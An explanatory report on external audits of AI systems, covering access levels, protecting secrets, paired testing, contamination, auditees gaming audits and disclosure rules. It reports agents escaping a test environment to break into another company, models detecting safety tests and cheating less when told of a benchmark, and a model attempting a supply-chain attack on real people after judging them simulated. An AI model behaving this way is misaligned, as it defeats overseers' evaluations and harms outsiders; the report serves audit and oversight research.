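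The levels measure confidence, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. For the hacking claim, a level 1 auditor could report that several weeks of tests found no serious help for attackers. A level 2 auditor would also repeat some of the developer's tests, check whether the developer had left out bad results, and confirm that the tested model was the one on sale.

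Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. Even the cheapest audit would cost an employer with 2,500 applicants at least $120 per applicant, which is unreasonable, but it is a small expense for a company that trains frontier models.

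In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-year. They judged levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, though both might be possible in 2027 if developers and funders invested soon. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The scheme makes it harder for a company to present a brief test as a full inspection. But it combines several things that can vary separately into a single number. An auditor might have months of deep access to one training run but know almost nothing about the rest of the company.

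### What auditors have piloted since

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, assessed whole companies rather than single releases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning. Participants also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, and decided which parts of it METR could publish. The assessment had a broader scope than a typical level 1 audit.

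The investigation of a serious incident at OpenAI was much narrower. OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model before release couldn't have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, called for outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

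Anthropic pledged to allow this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's pilots began in November on more limited terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on "what each evaluation needs".

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether models try to subvert human control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.
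- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week, on-site review of the company's own alignment tests.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, is to analyse model internals. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside white-box evaluation of a closed model, so this looks like an advance. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work.

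Apollo can talk to OpenAI's employees, but it can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can still use an engineer's remark to decide what to investigate, and it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said that the programme falls far short of what the company promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite finding. Apollo's pilot still resembles level 2 in its duration and in the material available on its chosen questions, but it doesn't cover the whole company. Level 3 requires the authority to examine any area of concern, which none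 of the four pilots has.

### "Appropriate" access under the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code allows three standards for this: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each:

| Access level | Standard in the code | Model access | Information | Time | When it might suit |
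|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best practice | Queries to several versions, including one without safety training | System prompt, topics in the training data, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| 2 | State of the art | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and filter responses | Adds detailed testing methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
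| 3 | More innovative | Adds all internal activity, gradients and full access to filters | Adds full test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Release decisions that depend on the results |

Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. That would be a clear improvement, since Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a developer may change its model so much in that time that the evaluators' version no longer matches the one it releases.

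The proposal would make negotiations more concrete, but it is the researchers' interpretation of the code, and they acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement. Their labels are also inconsistent, since they describe level 1 information as minimal but include performance figures for safety filters, and elsewhere they classify such figures as substantial.

A larger problem is that the proposal mostly infers best practice and the state of the art from what companies already provide. If every developer refuses white-box access, that access still counts as "more innovative" and nobody has to offer it. Regulators should instead start with the claim the developer wants to make and require enough access to test it. Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 access something developers can clearly provide today, so it would be a reasonable minimum for a claim that a new frontier model lacks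 a dangerous ability.

### Protecting secrets during an audit

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Criminals could get hold of a leaked model, and even word probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who works for several companies may also carry ideas from one to another. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes talks in which Anthropic and OpenAI raised this concern. The options included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

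*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies, sets out the developers' shared position. It holds that assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, while the company protects its training data and weights. Assessors should also show that they can handle secrets before receiving any. Those who run their own tests typically need more hands-on access than those who check the company's results. The Forum sees outside assessments as complementing internal safety work, and warns that fully repeating a company's tests may be infeasible if it would expose proprietary techniques.

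Limiting auditors to the "minimum necessary" access is a sensible rule if the company doesn't get to decide what is necessary. Reuters cites a person familiar with past dealings who said that valuable secrets can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation for disputes over access, and several ways to share sensitive material safely.

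The simplest way to give auditors access is on-site review, in which they work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts. Auditors can also work remotely through an interface that runs their analyses on the model without letting them copy it. Alternatively, the company can give them a mock model for developing their tests, then run those tests on the real one.

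A clean team is a small group that sees confidential material but stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Companies use these teams when negotiating mergers. In an audit of the résumé tool, two people could read the full training recipe and tell their colleagues only whether it penalised career breaks.

Secure enclaves, which use the same kind of isolated hardware as attestation, can let an auditor test a company's model without seeing the model or revealing the tests to the company. The software group OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in production. Charnock and colleagues note that current enclaves also require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

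These measures can't stop an auditor from remembering what they read, but companies already accept that risk with their own staff. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. Confidentiality agreements and limits on working for competitors are reasonable for both groups. Having employees watch the auditors is harder to justify, since it could reveal the tests to the company and discourage staff from speaking frankly. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company can't observe or influence.

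If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, with a fair process for resolving disagreements. As with a missing record, the company shouldn't benefit from the refusal, even though it doesn't prove that the company is hiding something. Suppose the résumé-tool vendor allows queries but won't show how it chose its training data, even to a clean team on the vendor's premises. The auditor can still report whether first names affect the scores. If another criterion requires the vendor to show that the tool was trained on reliable ratings, the auditor should mark that criterion as not met and explain what the vendor withheld.

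## Testing so that results hold outside the audit

An auditor with enough access still has to decide how to gather evidence. The auditor has to control the inputs to learn whether a first name changes a score, but needs records of real applicants to learn how many good ones an employer turned away last year. Most audits should combine at least two methods, because tightly controlled tests tend to be unlike real use.

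| Method | Use it when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paired inputs that differ in one attribute | The question is whether that attribute changes the result | It covers only the attributes the auditor thought to vary |
| Simulated user accounts | Results depend on a user's history, as on a job board | Programs don't behave quite like people |
| Data donated by real users | The question is what people actually experience | Volunteers may be unusual, and causes stay unclear |
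| Rerunning some of the developer's tests | The developer's results support the claim | The rerun repeats any flaw in the tests' design |
| Code and record review | The question is why something happened or who knew | Code alone doesn't show how a trained model behaves |
| Expert probing | Even one serious failure would change the decision | Failures found this way don't show how common they are |

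To test whether a job board shows women worse-paid jobs, an auditor could create 50 pairs of accounts that differ only in the stated sex, and have both accounts in each pair click on the same advertisements at the same time. Bandy distinguishes such "sock puppets" from "carrier puppets", whose actions affect the real system and possibly its users. An account that sends a fake application to a real employer is a carrier puppet, since the application could take an interview away from a real person. Someone at the employer should therefore know which applications are fake and remove them before recruiters choose whom to interview.

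Diakopoulos considers data donated by real people better evidence about an online feed than data from simulated users. But the auditor can't control what the donors did, so a difference between men's and women's feeds may reflect the donors' own earlier choices.

An auditor who reruns a developer's tests should pick them at random. If the developer misreported 20 of 200 results, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them 89% of the time. Code review was underused when Bandy surveyed the field in 2021, even though companies were publishing the code of more and more influential algorithms. Experts who probe a system can find problems that nobody had written a test for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing because each has gaps.

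### A paired-résumé test

The first criterion for the résumé tool allows at most 10 of 1,000 pairs to fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. To build the pairs, the auditor could start with 1,000 different call-centre résumés and make two copies of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Using dozens of names is better than using two, in case one name has an unusual effect. The names in a pair should suggest the same ethnicity and age, because comparing Emily with Jamal would mix the effects of sex and race. The auditor also has to change the email address, file name and any pronouns to match, then submit the copies separately and in random order.

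Because scores can vary between runs, the auditor should first run a pilot in which both copies are identical. If 25 of 1,000 identical pairs split, the tool would fail the criterion before anyone had changed a name, and the limit of 10 would need rethinking before the real test. Suppose only four split, and the real test then gives these results:

| | Woman's copy passes | Woman's copy fails |
|---|---|---|
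| Man's copy passes | 290 | 31 |
| Man's copy fails | 9 | 670 |

The tool fails because the two copies got different results in 40 of the 1,000 pairs, and the limit is 10. Only these split pairs help to show which sex the tool favours. The man's copy passed in 31 of them and the woman's in 9. If the names had no effect, a split pair would be equally likely to favour either, and a division at least this lopsided would occur about once in 1,500 tests. Across all the pairs, the men's copies passed 32.1% of the time and the women's 29.9%, an impact ratio of 0.93. An auditor who checked only the four-fifths rule would have found nothing wrong, because that ratio is above 0.8.

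Because the copies differed only in details that signal sex, those details caused the gap, though the test doesn't show why the tool reacts to them. The gap of 2.2 percentage points may be wrong for real applicants. A name that moves a score by one point can change the outcome only for someone near the cut-off, so an auditor who chose borderline résumés would find a larger gap than exists among typical applicants. Reporting the change in scores as well as outcomes makes it easier to see how much the gap depends on the choice of résumés.

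A test of names alone would miss a penalty for career breaks. The auditor could test for one with a second set of pairs in which only one copy has an 18-month employment gap. If the gap lowers the score, the auditor still needs data on real applicants to see whether more women than men have such gaps, and someone has to decide whether the employer has a good reason to care about them.

### Matching versions and avoiding familiar questions

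A good audit result may not hold outside the audit if the vendor sells a different version from the one the auditor tested, or if the model saw the test questions during training. The same is true if the test inputs are unrealistic or the system behaves differently during testing.

The version in use can change even during an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. An auditor who can see the files in use can compare their hashes with those of the audited version. If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the auditor can send résumés through an ordinary customer account on unannounced dates and run the same résumés on a saved copy of the audited version. If the two versions treat 2% of applicants differently,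 150 randomly chosen résumés have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The contract should permit these tests so that the auditor doesn't have to break the vendor's terms of service.

Contamination means test material has got into a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train general-purpose models on much of the public web. The model may then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. Keeping the test questions private reduces this risk, but the developer still sees them if the auditor runs them on the developer's servers.

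One check is to put a marker string, a long random code, in every file of the test. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. The auditor can also give the model the first half of the code and ask for the rest. If the missing half has 16 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, the chance of guessing it is about one in 18 quintillion, so a correct answer shows that the code was in the training data. A wrong answer proves very little, because the model may have read the file without memorising the code, or someone may have copied the questions to another website without the code.

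Auditors can also write new questions and compare a model's scores on them with its scores on the published ones. If a model gets 90% on the published questions and 75% on the new ones, it may have memorised some of the answers, or the new questions may be harder. Giving both sets to people who have seen neither can help show whether the new questions are harder. The résumé tool's auditor should also write new test résumés every year, because the vendor could have trained the tool on last year's.

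### Inputs that resemble real use

*P2NIA* (2025) shows that an external audit can be biased when the people in the auditor's test data differ from the system's real users. It proposes that the company release artificial data that imitates the system's behaviour without exposing anyone's records. This could make an audit more accurate, but only if the company produces the data honestly, so the auditor should compare some of it with the system's real decisions.

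Developers can test a new model on real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, deleting the old model's last reply and having the new model write another. The company used this method to predict how often several GPT-5 models would misbehave after release, and filed its predictions for one of them in advance. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate was 15 or about 7. Some estimates were off by a factor of roughly ten. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it can't replace expert probing for rare disasters.

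Replayed conversations also look less like tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional test material.

Outsiders rarely have access to a company's private conversations, but some users have volunteered theirs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. On average, their estimates were within a factor of about three of the real rates, which is good for data that old. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat for a first look at a chatbot but would need the company's own records to study an agent. Both studies come from OpenAI, which tested the method on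 its own models.

For the résumé tool, the equivalent is to run last year's real applications through the new version. The auditor should include the badly scanned ones, which a vendor's test set is likely to omit.

### When the auditee can adapt its answers

Many audits assume that the company answers the auditor as it would answer a customer. Godinot and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. According to the report, Meta repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found, so the regulators saw fewer scams. Data donated by users might have revealed this, because it would have included advertisements that users saw but the regulators' searches missed.

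A company may need to change very few answers. Suppose an auditor sends the résumé tool 200 men's and 200 women's résumés and allows a gap of five percentage points between their pass rates. If the real gap is six points, the vendor can pass by changing two answers, since each change moves one group's rate by half a point. Godinot and colleagues prove that the number of changes must be at least:

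m = (d − ε) × n

Here d is the real gap, ε is the allowed gap and n is the size of the smaller group. If only 40 of the 400 résumés came from women, one change would be enough.

The auditor can catch this by already knowing some of the answers, for example from an earlier, unannounced test through a customer account. If the auditor knows 50 of the 400 answers and the vendor can't tell which, two random changes have about a 23% chance of affecting at least one answer the auditor knows.

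Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the test inside a larger one. The vendor scores 2,000 résumés and commits to the answers, then a cryptographic method lets the auditor read 400 of them without the vendor learning which. If half the résumés came from women, the vendor would now have to change at least 10 answers to remove one point from the gap. That is the same proportion as two in 400, but a careful cheat would have to make extra changes in case the auditor's 400 showed a larger gap than the full 2,000. In calculations based on three real datasets, hiding the test this way often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The chance remained very small when the smaller group made up only 8% of the data. The real benefit may be lower, because a cleverer cheat might pass with fewer changes than the calculations assume.

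Auditors can also use reference data to detect altered answers, by checking whether the answers differ too often from labelled examples. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) tests this on census records and photographs of celebrities, where a company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. If the company knows the examples, they give no protection, because it can choose answers that fit them and still look fair. Private examples worked better, but even with up to 5,000 of them, the company could still hide some of the gap in three of the four cases. The exception was recognising smiles, where honest models' answers rarely differ, so altered answers stand out. People disagree much more about who is a good applicant, so the résumé tool probably resembles the cases in which some of the gap stayed hidden.

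A company can also answer the auditor honestly and change the model later. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate how much unfairness a company could add without changing any answer the auditor has seen. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the model passes 300 men and 260 women. The company could widen the gap by passing any of the 700 rejected men or rejecting any of the 260 successful women, for 960 possible changes. Even if the auditor checks 400 people and all of them are among those 960, the company can still make 560 changes and widen the gap by 560/1,000, or 56 percentage points.

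This is a worst case. Few vendors would want such a gap, and the ordinary models in the paper's experiments allowed smaller increases. The calculation also assumes that the auditor keeps only a list of old answers. An auditor with a saved copy of the model can score new résumés at any time and compare the results with those of the tool in use, so keeping the old answers unchanged wouldn't protect the vendor for long.

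Using several auditors may not solve the problem either. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that a company could use a dishonest auditor to contribute false results to a shared audit.

### Models that suspect a test

General-purpose models can detect signs of a test even if nobody at the company wants them to. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The research group Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

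The 96% doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. It may have considered the possibility and dismissed it, or believed it and acted as usual. An auditor also needs to know how often the model has the same suspicion in real use. The tests may be a fair guide to its behaviour if the rate is similar, but if the rate is much lower, the auditor has mostly seen how the model acts when it has a suspicion that it rarely has with customers.

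If an auditor runs 500 such tests and sees no misbehaviour, this would normally suggest a failure rate below about 0.6%. But if in 480 of them the model considered that it might be in a test, only the other 20 show how it behaves without that thought, and 20 clean tests can rule out only failure rates above about 14%. Even in those 20, the model may have suspected a test without writing it down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that help people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

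Evidence on how much suspicion changes behaviour is mixed:

- Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its own automated audit and connected awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimates whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.
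- In a quick experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. This was a single, rather artificial task, and the post calls the result very tentative.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse on safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose, or a false one, shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.

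An auditor therefore can't correct for a model's suspicion of being tested by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. But Peralice's method is a good check. The auditor can run the same tasks with and without an explicit mention of testing, and treat a large difference as a warning that good results may not hold outside the audit. A small difference is less reassuring if the model suspects a test even when none is mentioned.

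An auditor who dismisses bad behaviour because the model suspected a test could miss a real danger. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that spreads harm through software or suppliers the victims rely on) against real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

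Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include the assumptions they depend on. From the 500 clean tests, the auditor could conclude that the model behaved well under the test conditions, but would need evidence from real use before concluding that it behaves well for customers. If the company won't provide that evidence, the auditor should leave the question of real use open, no matter how many more tests of the same kind the company offers to run.

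## Reporting how the audit was done

Most readers of an audit report can't repeat the tests, so they have to judge the conclusion by what the auditor discloses about the work. Suppose the report on the résumé tool contains the finding "No significant gender bias (impact ratio 0.93)". The ratio is correct, but readers couldn't tell from this finding that the tool had failed the paired-résumé test.

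### What a reader needs

| Item | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|
| Who commissioned the audit, who paid and who chose the questions | Whether the auditor had a reason to be lenient |
| Target, version and settings | Whether the findings apply to the system now in use |
| Scope and exclusions | Which harms nobody looked for |
| Access given, and access refused | How much the auditor took on trust |
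| Methods and dates | Whether someone else could repeat the work |
| Thresholds, and when the auditor fixed them | Whether the limits moved after the results came in |
| Results of every planned test, with uncertainty | Whether the report leaves out bad news |
| The auditee's objections and the auditor's replies | Which facts are in dispute |
| Recommendations, each with a responsible person and a deadline | Whether anyone later acted on them |

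The report should list every request the auditor made for access, with the vendor's reason for each refusal. Refusals are easy to leave out, because a list of the three files the auditor got looks complete even if the auditor asked for five.

An auditor can also agree with a conclusion but find the argument for it weak, so it helps to grade the two separately. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) does this for Anthropic's claims about Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of the model's misaligned actions substantially enabling a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But it found significant issues with the analysis behind that conclusion, and was uncertain about the supporting claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR also graded each of its objections as minor, significant or critical (likely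 to affect the report's key conclusion), and none were critical. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Auditees usually see a draft, which lets them correct mistakes and also press for softer wording. METR (2026) dealt with this by publishing two reviews, one of the report it received in February and one of a revised version from March, with an appendix on the differences. It recommended that people read the February review.

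The March review also records how private answers changed METR's views. Anthropic told METR that its own SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Reporting only the first effect would have made the correction look entirely reassuring.

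### Rewriting the one-line finding

A usable version of the finding on the résumé tool might read as follows, with some invented details:

> Version 4.2 of the tool, with a cut-off of 70, failed the first-name criterion. On 12 May 2026 the auditor sent it 1,000 pairs of call-centre résumés that differed only in details signalling the applicant's sex. The two copies fell on opposite sides of the cut-off in 40 pairs (4.0%, 95% interval 3.0% to 5.4%). The employer and a representative of the applicants had set the limit at 10 pairs on 2 April. The man's copy passed in 31 of the 40 pairs and the woman's in 9, so men's copies passed 2.2 percentage points more often overall (95% interval 1.0 to 3.4). In a pilot with 1,000 pairs of identical résumés, the copies fell on opposite sides in 4 pairs. The vendor refused to show how it chose its training data, and the auditor could not establish the cause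 of the gap. The auditor did not test career breaks or disability. The vendor objects that the test résumés scored unusually close to the cut-off. The auditor agrees that this probably makes the gap larger than it would be among real applicants, but the criterion applied to these test pairs, so the tool still fails. The employer's head of recruitment should not renew the licence in June unless a corrected version passes the same test on new résumés.

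With the longer version, a reader who thinks a limit of 10 is too strict can see that the tool would have passed with a limit of 50. The vendor's engineers can repeat the test, and the employer can check whether it still runs version 4.2 with that cut-off. The original sentence was also wrong if "significant" meant statistically significant, because chance alone would rarely produce a split as uneven as 31 to 9. If the auditor meant that the gap was too small to matter, the report should have given the gap and explained why it didn't matter.

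The first page of the report should name whoever paid for the audit. The report can keep the impact ratio of 0.93 as long as it appears next to the failed criterion.

### What published standards ask for

The criterion audit by Lam and colleagues reports its verdict best, since the auditor publishes a result for each criterion. The vendor does most of the measuring, so readers also need to know which calculations the auditor repeated and which it only reviewed.

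AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI models. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations, so it mainly concerns the terms on which evaluators work. Those terms are important to readers, but they don't ensure that a test is valid, because a fully independent evaluator could still choose a poor benchmark or too small a sample.

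Government evaluators have concentrated on measurement. *Best Practice* is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Japan, Kenya, the UK, the US and the European Union. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades a model's answers. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) introduced the guidance, which is for evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses, in July 2026.

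The network wants evaluators to decide why they are testing before they start, and to refer to that purpose in their report. Its example is hiring, where one employer may worry most about missing strong candidates and another about letting weak ones through. Evaluators should record the model version, the test code, the settings and whether safeguards were on. They should also name the company that ran the model, because two providers can offer the same model with materially different capabilities. They should keep complete logs, including those of the grading model, and report the uncertainty in their results. If the model mentions that it may be in a test, they should report this and discuss how it could affect the results.

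The guidance is particularly useful for a mistake that readers would struggle to detect. Evaluators often try many prompts to find out what a model can do. If they report the best score on the same questions they used for tuning, that score is partly due to luck. Suppose a model's true score is 50% with each of 20 prompts. On 100 questions, the highest of the 20 scores would average about 59% if the scores were independent, and somewhat less if the prompts tended to succeed on the same questions.

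To avoid this, the network suggests setting aside 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score and not looking at them during tuning. Scoring on fewer questions makes the result less precise. For a model that scores 80%, the 95% interval is about 3.5 percentage points either way on 500 questions and about 7 on a quarter of them. The network presents the split as a rule of thumb. An evaluator with a large set of questions can tune on a smaller share. Evaluators should also document which settings they tried and discarded, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair.

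The guidance isn't a standard for audits. It leaves out the interpretation of results, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, and it doesn't cover agents in any depth. An evaluator who followed it could report that a model scored 72%, with an interval and every setting, and a buyer still wouldn't know whether 72% was good enough. Many of its recommendations are only to "consider" something, the same weak wording that let forensic laboratories satisfy their standard with little measurement.

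### The Illinois audit law

Illinois has made some of this disclosure a legal duty. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. The act's audit rules apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (including later fine-tuning). The company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The vendor of the résumé tool would almost certainly fall outside the law, even if it built the tool on a covered company's model.

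The Act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
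- a model evading the control of its developer or user

A large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's main section, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. That section requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who starts early that year will have little compliance history to examine.

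The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read material on its premises, keep it confidential, and not copy or remove it, and may also restrict note-taking. These are reasonable ways to protect model secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes may later struggle to defend a finding.

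The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry them out
- the names of the people involved in the audit, any conflicts of interest they have and how the auditor manages such conflicts
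- the methods and the nature of the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The signature attaches a person's name and reputation to the result, which is harder to dismiss than a company logo. But the auditor doesn't have to report several things a reader needs: which requests the developer refused, how uncertain the findings are and what the developer disputes. The Act's definitions also don't cover "substantially", so two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same missed deadline.

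The audit seems mostly procedural, because the developer writes the framework that the auditor checks. The same section of the Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. On a plain reading, the auditor must therefore also check whether the developer's public claims about risk fit its private evidence. It is not yet clear whether auditors will read their task that way, but this check would be the most valuable part of the audit.

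Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

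The state's officials are entitled only to the redacted report, even if they ask for the full one. But the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in their possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some anyway. Giving officials the full report would have been simpler, since the exemption already keeps it from the public.

A developer that skips the audit, publishes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A first fine might also cost no more than a thorough audit, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that prices for an audit at their second assurance level start at about $1 million. Damage to the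 company's reputation would probably deter violations more than the fine.

A developer can also comply by following a federal law that Illinois has designated as equivalent. That law must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own.

### What an auditee may withhold

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual two reasons for secrecy. Some information about safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both can be good reasons. Publishing an unfixed flaw in a safeguard would help attackers, though the auditor can often publish it once it is fixed. A public report should also leave out personal data about applicants and test questions the auditor wants to reuse. Embarrassment and the fear that a customer will cancel a contract aren't good reasons for secrecy.

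METR has four tests for redactions, which would suit other audits too. It describes the redactions' general scope, considers whether it agrees with the stated reasons, weighs the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency, and checks whether the hidden material bears on any of its substantive disagreements with the company. In the Opus 4.6 report, it reviewed five redactions, four of which Anthropic had labelled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought that disclosing any of the five would harm Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. It also noticed that one of the four passages labelled as intellectual property contained only commercially sensitive information.

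A reader can't apply these tests to an unexplained redaction. One explanation might read, "The vendor removed the names of two data suppliers as trade secrets. The auditor has seen them, and they do not affect any finding." Another might read, "The vendor removed three examples of qualified women whom the tool rejected. Without these examples, the auditor would have rated the tool higher." The second explanation reveals very little about the three women, but readers can see from it that the hidden evidence is unfavourable, and a regulator has grounds to ask for it.

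Sometimes a short statement is enough. When METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in 2026, it stated in one sentence that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

Layered reports reduce the conflict further by giving different readers different amounts of detail. Applicants rejected by the résumé tool could get a page with the audit's verdict, the version of the tool tested, what the audit excluded and an address for complaints. The employer could get the full methods and results, and a regulator could also see the training data and individual cases. But each summary could end up a little more reassuring than the fuller report it is based on.

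*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case of this. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the confidential version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

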